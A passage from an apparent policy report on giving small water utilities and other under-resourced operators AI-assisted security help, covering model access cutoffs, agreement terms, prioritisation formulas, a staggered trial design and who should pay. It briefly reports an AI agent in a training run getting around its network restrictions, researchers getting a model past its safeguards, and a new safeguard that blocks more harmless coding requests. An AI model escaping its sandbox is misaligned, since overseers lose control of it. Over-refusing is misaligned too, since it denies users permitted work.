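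Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 |
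| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Anthropic says the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The company found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the order to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. It also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

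Some defenders, including Dragos and Cisco, kept a strong model throughout. They still had the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not mention, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. But the EU agency ENISA lost the access Anthropic had offered it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who kept access.

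More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, which the letter said had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). But the letter also argued that other available models could do the same work. If so, defenders could have switched with little loss. SC Media reports that one critic, Zack Korman of the security start-up Embroidery, called the letter's statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Nobody seems to have measured how much patching the suspension delayed.

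The effect of a similar gap on small operators would depend on the route. An association's analyst who serves 25 utilities a year would fall about one utility behind in 19 days, even without another model. Monitoring would suffer much more, because without a model the five analysts in the earlier example could read only about 480 of the 5,000 alerts that arrive each day. Some 86,000 would go unread in 19 days unless simpler software sorted them.

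Using a second developer's models is only a partial safeguard. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, starting with partners that the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Older models are a better fallback, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. A provider could also keep a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer can switch it off.

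Intermediaries should also know which of their staff are foreign nationals. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map who had access, including indirectly through managed services. This could matter a good deal for the university centres that use students to judge findings, because a similar order would bar their international students.

Developers also withdraw access on their own initiative. OpenAI says that if risks rise, it may take steps such as cutting quotas, rechecking identities, lowering access tiers and removing users when it detects abuse. In September 2026 the company said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions. News reports treated this mainly as a pause in training, so defenders may have noticed little effect.

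Developers should be free to pause a model that misbehaves, and a program for small operators must be able to withstand the interruption. Restored access may also be narrower. For example, the safeguard Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

### Terms for a participation agreement

A state or an association should draft one agreement for all its utilities, because a town without a lawyer on staff won't negotiate its own. The terms for the two-person utility might be as follows, with suggested time limits.

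| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The helper examines only the listed devices and files, and the scanning permission form is attached |
| Data | The helper deletes settings and diagrams after 30 days, and findings 30 days after a confirmed repair, unless the law requires longer; nobody trains a model on them |
| Theft of data | The helper phones within 24 hours and lists the exposed weaknesses |
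| Disclosure | The helper tells a regulator nothing except in immediate danger to the public; each side tells the other about a records request within two working days |
| AI agents | Agents read copies only; the named operator or deputy approves every change to control equipment, and a person makes it |
| Running by hand | The staff practise twice a year and keep an offline backup |
| Loss of the model | The helper tells the utility within a day, switches to a fallback model it has already tested, and has people finish open findings |
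| Planned changes | The utility gets 90 days' notice of new limits, or of the end of subsidised access |
| Leaving | Either side can leave on 60 days' notice; the helper closes its logins, and the utility keeps its equipment list and records |
| Damage | The helper carries insurance for its mistakes |

The notice period covers only changes that a developer can plan. Anthropic had no warning of the June directive, so in a case like that the utility would rely on the fallback model and the people behind it.

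Liability for damage will probably be the hardest term to settle. Software companies usually limit their liability in their standard terms, and a firm that works for free has little reason to accept more. Some states also restrict public bodies' ability to promise to cover a contractor's losses. Without insurance, a town whose pump stopped after bad advice would probably pay for the repair itself. A state or foundation could buy one policy covering every helper in its program, and the insurer would probably require many of the safeguards in the table.

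## Which small operators should be served first, and by which route?

An association analyst can help about 25 utilities a year. At that rate, most of the country's small water systems would wait years for help, so a program needs a defensible way to choose which to serve first.

Three hypothetical operators illustrate the choice. The first is the two-person utility described earlier, which serves a town of 3,000 and has a cellular modem that exposes its well-house controller to the internet. The second serves 9,000 people and the regional hospital. It has no known exposed equipment, and a contractor maintains its computers one day a month. The third serves a city of 80,000, which has two IT staff for all its departments and dozens of pump stations that they have never checked.

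### Three meanings of need

If need means the harm caused when the service fails, the city comes first, because 80,000 people could lose their water. The attacks of July 2026 give this some support. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a tally by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, of 55 attacks in nine states. The worst was in Georgia, where attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, lowering the water pressure. The think tank graded that attack "medium" and all the others lower. It was probably the attack in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where officials briefly told residents to boil their water, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Clayton County has about 300,000 residents, while Braham has about 1,700, none of whom lost service.

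Customer numbers don't count everyone who depends on the water. A hospital needs it to run dialysis and sterilise instruments, so a two-day failure at the system of 9,000 might do more harm than the same failure in a suburb twice its size.

If need means the likelihood of attack, the town comes first. CPO Magazine reports that CISA considers most of these attacks opportunistic, with intruders scanning the internet for vulnerable water systems. Braham's mayor told NPR that the attackers were looking for vulnerable technology, not his town in particular. The FBI (2026) had seen the July method used on only two models of Rockwell controller, and CISA's July bulletin (2026) warned that attackers were targeting water entities of all sizes. An exposed controller is therefore probably the best predictor of an attack, regardless of the operator's size. The city ranks second because any of its pump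 stations might have an unrecorded modem.

Some attackers may choose their victims, however. Jake Braun, a founder of the Water Watch Center's parent project, told NPR that Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military sites and data centres. Philip Stupak warned at the conference that MeriTalk covered that an adversary could attack a small water provider to disrupt the data centre it supplies. A Small Wars Journal article suggests that Minnesota had 36 of the 55 attacks because of its prominence in the year's elections. But the cluster could also have appeared because one integrator set up many towns' modems in the same way, or because the state was quick to look for cases. If deliberate targeting became common, the system that supplies the hospital would move up the list.

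Need can also mean having no other help. By this measure, the town again comes first, followed by the hospital's supplier with its contractor, and then the city. Regal writes in *Cybersecurity on Tap* that small utilities depend on local politicians' willingness to raise water rates. In one survey, 52% of full-time operators planned to retire within ten years, so a utility that copes today because of one experienced employee may no longer be able to in 2030.

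Size is an unreliable guide to this kind of need. Stupak said that medium-sized utilities typically have separate IT and OT groups, but our city has one IT employee for every 40,000 residents. Regal also cites the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that more than 70% of the water systems it inspected had violated a law requiring risk assessments and emergency plans. That law covers only systems serving more than 3,300 people, so the finding excludes the smallest systems but is good evidence about mid-sized ones.

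A utility may also have too few staff and still be hard to attack. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he kept remote technology out of his system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. A program that ranked utilities only by how short-staffed they are might send him a security analyst he hardly needs.

The three operators therefore rank differently under each meaning:

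| Meaning of need | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the service fails | City | Hospital's supplier | Town |
| Likelihood of attack | Town | City | Hospital's supplier |
| Lack of other help | Town | Hospital's supplier | City |

### The selection rules in use

Anthropic's rule for Project Glasswing is based only on harm, usually to more than 100 million people. New York City's water system, the country's largest, supplies fewer than ten million, so no American water utility comes close to that threshold on its customers alone. A company that makes controllers might well meet the rule, but the rule would be a poor guide for allocating repair visits or monitoring, which help one operator at a time. Anthropic plans to prioritize more essential infrastructure providers in future expansions but has not published how it would choose among them.

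OpenAI's list of priority sectors leaves out hospitals, although the same announcement mentions health systems near its end. The list finishes with "other organizations with limited security resources", which could cover almost anyone. All three of our operators qualify, but the announcement doesn't rank them. Because OpenAI wants the subsidy used up quickly, it will probably go to whoever can apply and start work soonest.

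The Water Watch Center's limit of 10,000 customers is easy to check and keeps large utilities from using up the free service. But it excludes our city, and it doesn't rank the 45,000 or so systems that qualify. The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *DEF CON Franklin and National Rural Water Association Launch Water Watch Center* (2026) reports that the center is working with a Maryland group to find rural utilities, particularly those that supply military and intelligence sites. That choice is based on potential harm, and perhaps on who is likely to be a target, rather than on size.

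WaterISAC (2026) applies the same size limit to a year of free membership and also requires the utility to belong to the National Rural Water Association. The association's state affiliates have over 31,000 members. Even if all of them were community water systems, about 19,000 other community water systems would not be members.

A program that sets no order serves whoever asks first, which avoids judging anybody's worth but favours well-connected operators. Medical ethicists have studied this problem because hospitals also have to ration. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, by the ethicist Govind Persad and his colleagues, rejects waiting lists because they favour well-off people and are open to corruption. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* describes a similar worry among members of the public who discussed intensive care during the pandemic, that people with better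 access to a hospital might get there sooner. Among utilities, the early applicants are those with somebody who reads the security press or attends the association's conference. The 100 or so utilities that contacted the Water Watch Center in its first 15 weeks are probably better connected than the ones that did not.

| Rule | Town of 3,000 | Hospital's supplier, 9,000 | City of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
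| Attack could affect 100 million | Out | Out | Out |
| Priority sectors | In, unranked | In, unranked | In, unranked |
| Under 10,000 customers | In, unranked | In, unranked | Out |
| First come, first served | Probably late | Depends on the contractor | Probably early |

None of these rules depends on whether the operator has an exposed device, although a scan can often reveal this without contacting anyone.

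### A formula for priority

A program could combine the different meanings of need in one score:

priority = chance of a damaging attack × harm × share of that risk the service removes ÷ cost

Suppose the service is a scan from outside, followed by a helper who gets the repairs done. The effort is the helper's time in hours, and the harm is the number of people without safe water multiplied by the days they go without. In all three places, an attack leaves each customer without safe water for two days. The hospital counts as an extra 30,000 person-days of harm. All the figures are invented.

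| | Town of 3,000 | Hospital's supplier, 9,000 | City of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a damaging attack in a year | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Harm (person-days) | 6,000 | 48,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of risk removed | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Harm prevented in a year (person-days) | 360 | 288 | 480 |
| Helper's hours | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| **Harm prevented per hour** | **9.0** | **4.8** | **2.4** |

The town's expected harm is 10% of 6,000 person-days, or 600 a year. The service removes 60% of that, or 360, because most of the town's risk comes from one controller. The service takes 40 hours, so each hour prevents nine person-days. It removes a smaller share of the city's risk because that risk is spread over dozens of pump stations and an office network.

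The city has the most harm to prevent, and it would come first if the helper had time for everybody. But the helper has only 200 hours, so the ranking divides the harm prevented by the hours of help required. Those 200 hours could prevent 480 person-days of harm in the city or 1,800 in five towns like the first.

Small changes to the figures reorder the list:

| Change | Town | Hospital's supplier | City | Comes first |
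|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Town |
| The town's chance of attack is 2%, because it has unplugged the controller | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Hospital's supplier |
| The hospital counts as 100,000 person-days | 9.0 | 11.8 | 2.4 | Hospital's supplier |
| The city also has an exposed controller (10% chance, service removes 30%) | 9.0 | 4.8 | 24.0 | City |
| The city's staff do most of the legwork (50 hours) | 9.0 | 4.8 | 9.6 | City |
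| The town's council won't pay for repairs (service removes 10%) | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Hospital's supplier |

A score this sensitive can't settle a close decision, but it does show which facts are worth finding out. Exposure is the easiest of these to check. The town drops from first to last when it disconnects its controller from the internet, and the city jumps far ahead if an exposed controller is found at a pump station. A program should therefore scan every operator lightly before ranking any of them, and save its more intensive help for those with something exposed. Some of these scans will miss undocumented modems, as CISA warned in July, so the helper should also ask the integrators which sites they connected.

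The chance of attack is the least reliable estimate. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 internet-exposed water systems were attacked that month. If one in ten of the 45,000 small systems has an exposed device, as assumed earlier, 100 attacks would have hit about 2% of the exposed systems in a single bad month. Most of the attacks did little harm, so the town's 10% a year is probably too high. Dividing all three chances by ten would change every score but not the ranking, which depends only on how the operators compare with each other.

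Estimates of harm are easier to improve, because a helper can ask each utility which customers could not go a day without water and how long its stored water would last.

### Serving the worst-off first

The last two rows of the table will bother many people. The city overtakes the town because the city's staff can do the work, and the town falls to last place because its council can't pay. In both cases the town ranks lower because of the lack of staff and money that made it a candidate for help.

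Doctors face the same conflict when they allocate donor organs. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes two aims that are often at odds, favouring the patients who are worst off and getting the greatest total benefit. The town's residents did not choose a poor utility, and they need safe water as much as anybody in the city. The city could also raise its rates or hire a contractor, while Braham's mayor told reporters that upgrades were very costly for such a small municipality (Tom's Hardware, *Iran suspected of conducting cyberattacks on US water suppliers in 45 municipalities*, 2026). If helpers always go where their hours achieve most, the operators who can already act on advice will improve and the others will not.

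But an hour spent on a utility that can't act protects nobody. Persad and his colleagues objected to treating the sickest patients first partly because it ignores their prognosis. If the town's council won't pay, 40 hours of help there would prevent 60 person-days of harm, compared with 192 at the hospital's supplier. The people who would be spared those 192 person-days also have a claim to help, and some are patients from the town. To put the town first, a program would have to count a day without water there as more than three times as bad as a day without it at the hospital's supplier. Some people would accept a weight of two, but a weight above three is harder to defend.

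Better inputs remove part of this disagreement. The formula should count only the risk that would remain if the service were not offered. If there is an even chance that the city would have bought the same help itself, its figure falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

The town's low score also assumes that the helper gives it the same service as everybody else. The helper could instead spend 80 hours on the town, drafting the request to the council, finding a grant and going to the well house with the integrator. If that restored the share of risk removed to 60%, the town would score 4.5, almost level with the hospital's supplier. The helper would spend twice the hours and prevent six times the harm. Some towns will still score low on any route, and a program could set aside a fixed part of its hours for them, perhaps a quarter. Those hours should go to operators that have an exposed device and no security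 staff, since a visit to a utility like Huston's would achieve little.

### Matching routes to operators

The right route depends on how attackers reach an operator and who is available to act on a finding. Water has by far the best recent evidence, while most other sectors have one informative case each.

Hospitals and schools mainly face ransomware. *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (Campus Technology, 2023) quotes a CISA official who described many of them as "target rich, resource poor". St. Margaret's Health in Illinois closed its Spring Valley hospital in 2023, citing among its reasons a 2021 ransomware attack that had stopped it from billing insurers for months. A scan for exposed devices would not have been enough there, because a hospital needs somebody watching for intruders at night. Schools are also vulnerable through the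 software they share. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy student and teacher records from PowerSchool, a supplier to thousands of school districts, and no single district could have prevented it.

Electric cooperatives are often larger than small water systems and more likely to employ engineers. Delta-Montrose Electric Association in Colorado lost most of its internal computer functions and about two decades of records in a 2021 attack, but the power stayed on. If that is typical, a cooperative should protect its office network and records early, and keep both well separated from the equipment that controls the lines.

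Government examiners check community banks regularly. These banks usually rent their main systems from a few large suppliers, which makes the suppliers a shared weak point. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on C-Edge Technologies, which serves small Indian banks, briefly cut off nearly 300 of them from the country's payment network. A developer would probably protect more banks by helping one such supplier than by giving 300 banks an account each.

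For small water systems, a letter might work better than an email when the scan finds a problem. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, wrote to the operators of German websites that were leaking information, using addresses they had looked up by hand. Letters raised the repair rate by up to 25 percentage points compared with emails. Describing in detail how an attacker could exploit the leak sometimes lowered the rate. Letters did less well in earlier work by Stock and colleagues, but those went only to owners who had already ignored emails.

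| Operator | How attackers have done harm | Who can act | First route | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small water system | Took over exposed controllers | One to three people, plus an integrator | Outside scan, then a letter, a call and a repair visit through the rural water association | Monitoring |
| Mid-sized city's water department | Same, across many sites | A few IT staff with other duties | Scan and packaged findings from a shared analyst | Model access, if the staff ask for it |
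| Rural hospital | Ransomware | Some IT staff, rarely at night | Managed detection and response | Packaged findings on medical devices |
| Electric cooperative | Ransomware in office systems | Engineers and some IT staff | Managed detection and response | Findings through the cooperatives' own associations |
| Community bank | Attack on a shared supplier | Contractors, under regular examination | Findings sent to the supplier | The bank's existing security provider |
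| School district | Ransomware, and theft from shared software | Few, often shared between districts | Findings sent to the software supplier, and monitoring through a regional education agency | Outside scan |
| Town or county office | Ransomware and stolen passwords | One IT employee or none | Monitoring that the state buys for everybody | Packaged findings through MS-ISAC |

Raw model access appears only once in the table, as a later option for the city. The city's two IT staff could use it if someone else had already removed the urgent exposures, though even they may prefer to call an analyst.

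An operator's capacity should take priority over its sector. Some school districts have ten security staff and could run a model themselves, while a rural hospital whose one technician also repairs the beds is more like a small water system. NPR also reported that WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, has around 400 members, which is under 1% of community water systems. A program that worked only through WaterISAC would miss nearly all the operators in the first row.

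### A staggered start as a test

After ranking, a program will have many operators with nearly the same score. Suppose the Water Watch Center had 400 small utilities with exposed devices and similar scores, and staff to serve 200 at a time. It could draw lots to choose which 200 start now and which start after 90 days. The helpers would do the same work in the same total time, and the Center could see from the second group's 90-day wait what would have happened to the first group without help.

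This would answer a question that no program for small operators has yet answered. CISA reported that organisations newly enrolled in its scanning reduced their exposure by 20% on average within three months, but it had no comparison group. In a staggered start, the result might look like this:

| After 90 days | Started now | Started later |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities with an exposure at the beginning | 200 | 200 |
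| Exposure still open | 110 | 150 |
| Share still open | 55% | 75% |

The service accounts for closed exposures at around 40 utilities. A before-and-after count would give 90, but the comparison shows that about 50 of those would have closed theirs anyway.

The trial would go in this order:

1. The center scans all 400 utilities and records what is open.
2. It phones every utility with an open controller that day, whichever group the utility will join.
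3. It sorts the utilities by size and type of equipment, and draws lots within each group.
4. The first 200 get the full service, with a helper who arranges the repairs.
5. After 90 days it scans all 400 again, checks each closed exposure over several days, and then starts work with the other 200.

Because everyone gets the warning call in the second step, the trial can measure only what the extra help adds, not what the warning does. But leaving strangers in control of a pump for 90 days to measure the warning's effect would be indefensible, and being wrong about the value of hands-on help would be more expensive than being wrong about the value of a warning.

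Researchers have delayed warnings for longer when less was at stake. Maass and colleagues waited a month before notifying 304 website operators. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), a study of warnings to advertising companies, also notified its comparison group only at the end, and defends this as the lowest-risk design that could measure the warnings' effect.

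The center may need to explain to the utilities why it is drawing lots. The public panel on intensive care rejected a lottery as inappropriate "when it's people lives" and preferred first come, first served. In this case the draw decides only who waits 90 days, and nobody loses a place. It also protects the center from managers or politicians who ask to go first.

Utilities in the two groups can affect each other. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that recipients who get different treatment may learn about each other, for instance when the same provider runs their systems. An integrator who fixes a modem for a utility in the first group may well fix the same modem for his other customers a week later, which would make the service look less effective than it is. So the center should put all of one integrator's utilities in the same group.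 Maass and colleagues handled a similar problem by excluding websites whose leaks came from a common source.

The main measure should be the share of utilities with any exposure still open after 90 days. The center must count every utility in the group it drew, including those that never returned a call, because leaving them out would make the service look more effective than it is. It can measure both groups from outside with the same scanner, so it doesn't need to rely on utilities' own reports. When an exposure appears closed, the center should search again under the utility's name, in case only the internet address has changed. It should also visit a sample of utilities, since some may have replaced an exposed controller with a remote-access program that the scanner can't see.

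Counting attacks would not work as a way to compare the groups, because there would be too few. Even if one in 50 exposed utilities suffered a damaging attack each year, a group of 200 would expect only about one attack in 90 days, and which group it fell in would be a matter of chance.

If a quarter of utilities would have closed their exposures anyway, a trial with two groups of 200 could reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. With the 100 or so utilities that had contacted the center by November, split into groups of 50, the difference would have to be about 26 points. Putting all of an integrator's customers in the same group raises these minimums further. The center could pool its utilities with those in Texas's pilot, or repeat the draw with each new batch of applicants and combine the results.

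The trial would also provide data for two figures in the formula that are now guesses. The difference between the groups would give the share of exposures the service closes, a fair stand-in for the share of risk it removes, and the helpers' timesheets would give the cost. If small utilities close far more exposures with help and mid-sized cities close hardly any more, the center would have a better reason for its size limit than it has now.

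## Who should bear the cost?

Someone has to pay the helper, the integrator who makes the repairs, and the company that sells the new controller. AI developers have mostly offered access to their own models, which is a small part of the total cost.

### One utility's bill

The table estimates the cost of a first year of help for the two-person utility, excluding its own staff's time. As in the earlier example, an association's analyst spends 60 hours judging 40 findings, and an integrator makes six repairs. An analyst who costs $150,000 a year with overheads and works 1,500 hours costs $100 an hour. The model's price is the one Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. The other figures are assumptions.

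| Item | What it pays for | Cost | Do usage credits cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | 20 million tokens read, 1 million written | $600 | Yes |
| Checking | 60 hours of an analyst's time | $6,000 | No |
| Delivery | 10 hours of writing up, phone calls and a visit | $1,000 | No |
| Repair | Six jobs by the integrator at $900 each | $5,400 | No |
| Replacement equipment | One unsupported controller, installed and tested | $8,000 | No |
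| Upkeep | A year of rescans, rechecks and monitoring software | $5,000 | Only the model's share |
| **Total** | | **$26,000** | **About 2%** |

Small controllers usually sell for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and programming and testing a replacement often costs more than the device. One utility may need no new equipment while another needs a dozen controllers, but credits cover only a small share of the cost in either case. Even if the model used ten times as many tokens, credits would cover only about a fifth of the total.

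OpenAI may cover more than the table suggests, because its offer also includes training and technical support. Help Net Security, however, treats the whole $1 billion as credit. If OpenAI's staff also checked the findings, the company would pay about a quarter of the total cost.

### What $1 billion in credits would buy

The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative estimates that 91% of roughly 50,000 community water systems, or about 45,500, serve fewer than 10,000 people. If OpenAI's whole $1 billion were split evenly among them, each would get about $22,000. That would pay most of the $26,000 bill if it came as cash, but credits would cover only the $600 for the model, and the utility would have no use for the rest.

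The six-month deadline makes the credits even harder to use. The two employees can spare 104 hours in that time, so they would have to spend more than $200 of credits an hour. The water systems also have to share the money with the other priority sectors and, later, other countries.

Few providers of managed services publish prices that a small utility could compare. *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016) quoted an unnamed industry official who put the price of one federal scheme at around $5,000 a month. In that scheme, providers used classified information to filter an energy company's internet traffic, which is a different service from managed detection and response, and the price is about a decade old. At that price, $22,000 in cash would buy a little over four months of service, but credits couldn't pay for any of it. The same cash would replace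 two controllers at the $8,000 each assumed in the table, with $6,000 left over.

Divided equally among small water systems, Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits comes to about $2,200 per system, and its $4 million in donations to open-source security groups comes to $88. Anthropic did not intend the credits for water systems. If its roughly 200 partners shared them equally, each would get $500,000. The donations are more flexible because the groups can use them to hire people, but they make up less than 4% of the package.

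Neither company's announcement gives a figure for the credits that recipients have used. If OpenAI's recipients used theirs at an even pace, they would have used about $500 million by early December 2026. Even that total would be little evidence of use by small operators, because 2,000 large organisations using $500,000 each could exhaust the $1 billion without reaching a single small town. A target for using up credits favours heavy users, and the operators in greatest need use very little.

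Credits are worth much more to a provider that already has analysts than to an operator without them. In the earlier example of a firm monitoring 500 utilities, a model saved the work of up to 47 analysts. At $150,000 each, that would be up to about $7 million a year, or $14,000 per utility. Even a much smaller saving could be many times the cost of the tokens. A developer that can give only credits should therefore give most of them to providers and sector bodies.

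### Four reasons to charge somebody

People who argue over who should bear a cost like this tend to rely on one of four principles. The first is that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, as a factory pays to clean up its waste. The second is that whoever benefits from protection should pay, as a homeowner pays for a lock. The third is that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should pay, because that keeps the total cost down. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this idea in 1970. The fourth is that whoever can afford it should pay, so that nobody goes without an essential service.

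The principles point to different payers, and no payer meets all four well. The ratings below are judgments.

| Possible payer | Creates the risk | Benefits from protection | Can prevent harm cheaply | Can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Partly, and increasingly | Indirectly | For flaws in code | Yes |
| Equipment makers | Partly | Indirectly | For products still on sale | Usually |
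| The utility's customers | Partly, if they resist higher rates | Most directly | Sometimes | Depends on the utility's size |
| Data centres | Slightly, by attracting attackers | Where they buy the water | No | Yes |
| Federal and state governments | No | On the public's behalf | By buying for many utilities at once | Yes |
| Philanthropy | No | No | No | For pilots |
| Insurers | No | Through fewer claims | By setting conditions | Yes, from premiums |

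### AI developers

Models that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so AI developers create part of the risk they are offering to reduce. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) argues that advances in AI have made American water systems more vulnerable. Offers of $1 billion suggest that AI developers can also afford to pay.

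Developers' responsibility has limits. The July intruders mostly got into controllers that someone had left open to the internet, a weakness much older than any frontier model. On this principle, developers should pay for the work their models add, such as checking thousands of new findings and releasing patches before attackers can use the same flaws. They owe much less towards replacing a controller that was already obsolete when they started selling models.

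Free credits are also a way to win customers. A county that writes its security procedures around one company's product during six free months may find it hard to switch, and Glasswing partners pay full price once their credits run out. Developers could reply that nobody has to stay and that free help is better than none. That is a reasonable answer for a bank with an IT department, but a weaker one for a town whose only written procedure depends on the product.

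A developer could deal with most of this objection by giving cash to a neutral body, such as an association of water utilities, and letting it choose the products and hire the staff. This would not have to cost the developer more. Suppose running the models costs OpenAI 40 cents for every dollar of credit, which is a guess. A billion dollars of credits would then cost it $400 million if recipients used them all. For the same $400 million, it could give $300 million in credits, which would cost it $120 million, and $280 million in cash. The cash would pay for a year of work by the 1,800 analysts needed to check every small system once.

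OpenAI would have to give up some future customers and trust another organisation to spend its money. It might also fear that the organisation would spend the money slowly, since finding 1,800 qualified analysts would take much longer than six months. OpenAI could start with $28 million and 180 analysts, and add more as the organisation showed that utilities were finishing repairs.

### Equipment makers and integrators

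Equipment makers can often fix a weakness for less than anyone else. Suppose 5,000 small utilities use a controller that accepts commands from anyone who connects. If the maker spends $200,000 on an update that requires a password, the cost is $40 per utility. Sending an integrator to each utility at $900 a visit would cost $4.5 million. Utilities would still have to install the update, but new controllers would come with it.

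A maker that still sells one of these controllers with a default password or none knows by now that customers use it online, usually through an added modem. It is a poor excuse for that maker to say that it designed the controller for a closed network and somebody else connected it. The same defense is fair for an old product whose manual warned against putting it online.

Some towns also take on risk through the brand of equipment they buy. Commonplace's *America's Glaring Infrastructure Vulnerability* recounts how CyberAv3ngers took over controllers at the water system of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, a town of 9,200, in November 2023 because the manufacturer, Unitronics, was Israeli. The town could hardly have expected this, but Unitronics was far better placed to foresee the risk and warn its customers.

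The EU is moving towards making manufacturers bear the cost. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell connected products there to deliver them with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. The main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will pass on some of the cost through higher prices, so utilities will pay a little more for each purchase instead of a large sum after an attack.

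This does nothing for a controller installed in 2009 by a company that has since closed. It also does not cover integrators, who decide how the equipment connects. Utilities can set conditions for integrators in their contracts, and EPA publishes a procurement checklist with a version for integrators and managed service providers. A town with only one integrator nearby has little power to insist on such conditions, so a state could attach them to every contract it helps pay for.

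### Water customers and data centres

The people who drink the water benefit most directly from protecting it, and utilities normally recover their costs through water rates. Charging customers also gives the council a reason to compare a $900 repair with the damage an attack could do. But small utilities have few customers to share a fixed cost.

Mogollon Water Management, an Arizona company, operates water systems with between 29 and roughly 1,100 service connections, according to Circle of Blue's *Broke and on their own, small water systems lose ground*. At $5,000 a month per system, monitoring would cost about $55 a year per connection in the largest system and about $2,070 in the smallest. Most households could afford the first amount, though some would struggle, but no council or board could seriously propose the second.

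The company's founder says that the volunteers on these systems' boards know there is money for water but often don't know where to find it or how to apply. Most have never run a capital project of more than $50,000. As a result, they have difficulty using the grants and loans that might relieve their customers.

Political pressure keeps rates low even where customers could pay more, which Regal argues leads to chronic underfunding. Concern about higher rates was one reason for the lawsuit against the 2023 federal cybersecurity rules, according to The Record.

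Commonplace argues that voluntary protection has failed and that the government should hold private owners accountable. Its case is strongest for large private companies that cut security to protect their profits. But it also notes that many local operators can't afford one IT employee, and a fine would take money from the customers who need the repair. A fairer rule would require utilities above a certain size to pay for their own security and cap what smaller ones must contribute at a fixed amount per connection.

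Data centres can use a great deal of water for cooling, can afford to contribute to a small utility's security, and may make that utility more attractive to attackers. MeriTalk reported that participants at an October 2026 conference suggested incentives for companies that depend on local water, including data centre companies, to help cover security costs.

For a utility negotiating to supply a new data centre, this could be the easiest source of funding. The utility could write the cost of monitoring and new controllers into the supply contract. The customer has an obvious interest in agreeing, and $26,000 is very little compared with the cost of a data centre.

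Most small utilities will never have a data centre as a customer, so this money would bypass the typical small town. A utility that does have one might also give the pumps serving it priority over those serving its poorest streets. A state could instead collect a small charge from all data centres and spend it on every small system in their region. The companies would object, with some justification, that they were paying for towns whose water they don't use. The charge is easier to justify for an AI developer's data centre, because the developer also creates part of the risk.

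### Federal and state governments

A small utility can't be expected to defend itself against a foreign military on its own budget. If Iran was behind the July attacks, protecting Braham's well was partly national defence, which taxpayers normally fund. Governments can also buy monitoring for thousands of utilities at once. Texas spent $135 million to create its Cyber Command, a little over $4 per resident.

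Existing federal funding mostly doesn't reach small water systems. A 2021 law created a grant program to reduce cybersecurity risks and strengthen water systems against natural hazards, but only for systems serving 10,000 or more people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In August 2025, EPA (2025) announced over $9 million through this program for midsize and large systems. Split among the roughly 4,500 community systems of that size, this would be about $2,000 each. Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) called it "only a drop in the bucket," and FDD (2025) asked for a separate cybersecurity grant program and priority for smaller systems.

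Small systems can get advice more easily than money. EPA's *Strengthening and Integrating Cybersecurity Measures into State Revolving Fund (SRF) Funded Projects* (2025) describes an assessment that ends with a template for a plan to reduce risks. The contractor who carries out the assessment shares the assessment report only with the utility, not with the regulator.

The Department of Agriculture already pays for circuit riders to visit rural utilities, and in 2025 it completed a year-long pilot of a cybersecurity version. According to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), the pilot included 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts with utilities, which engaged most willingly when someone explained things in person and in plain language. Both the House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill, the main law on agriculture and rural programs, now include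 a cyber circuit rider program. Another bill would create grants towards WaterISAC's dues, but it is stuck in a subcommittee. Circuit riders would probably do more good than the grants, because utilities that join WaterISAC receive alerts their staff may have no time to act on.

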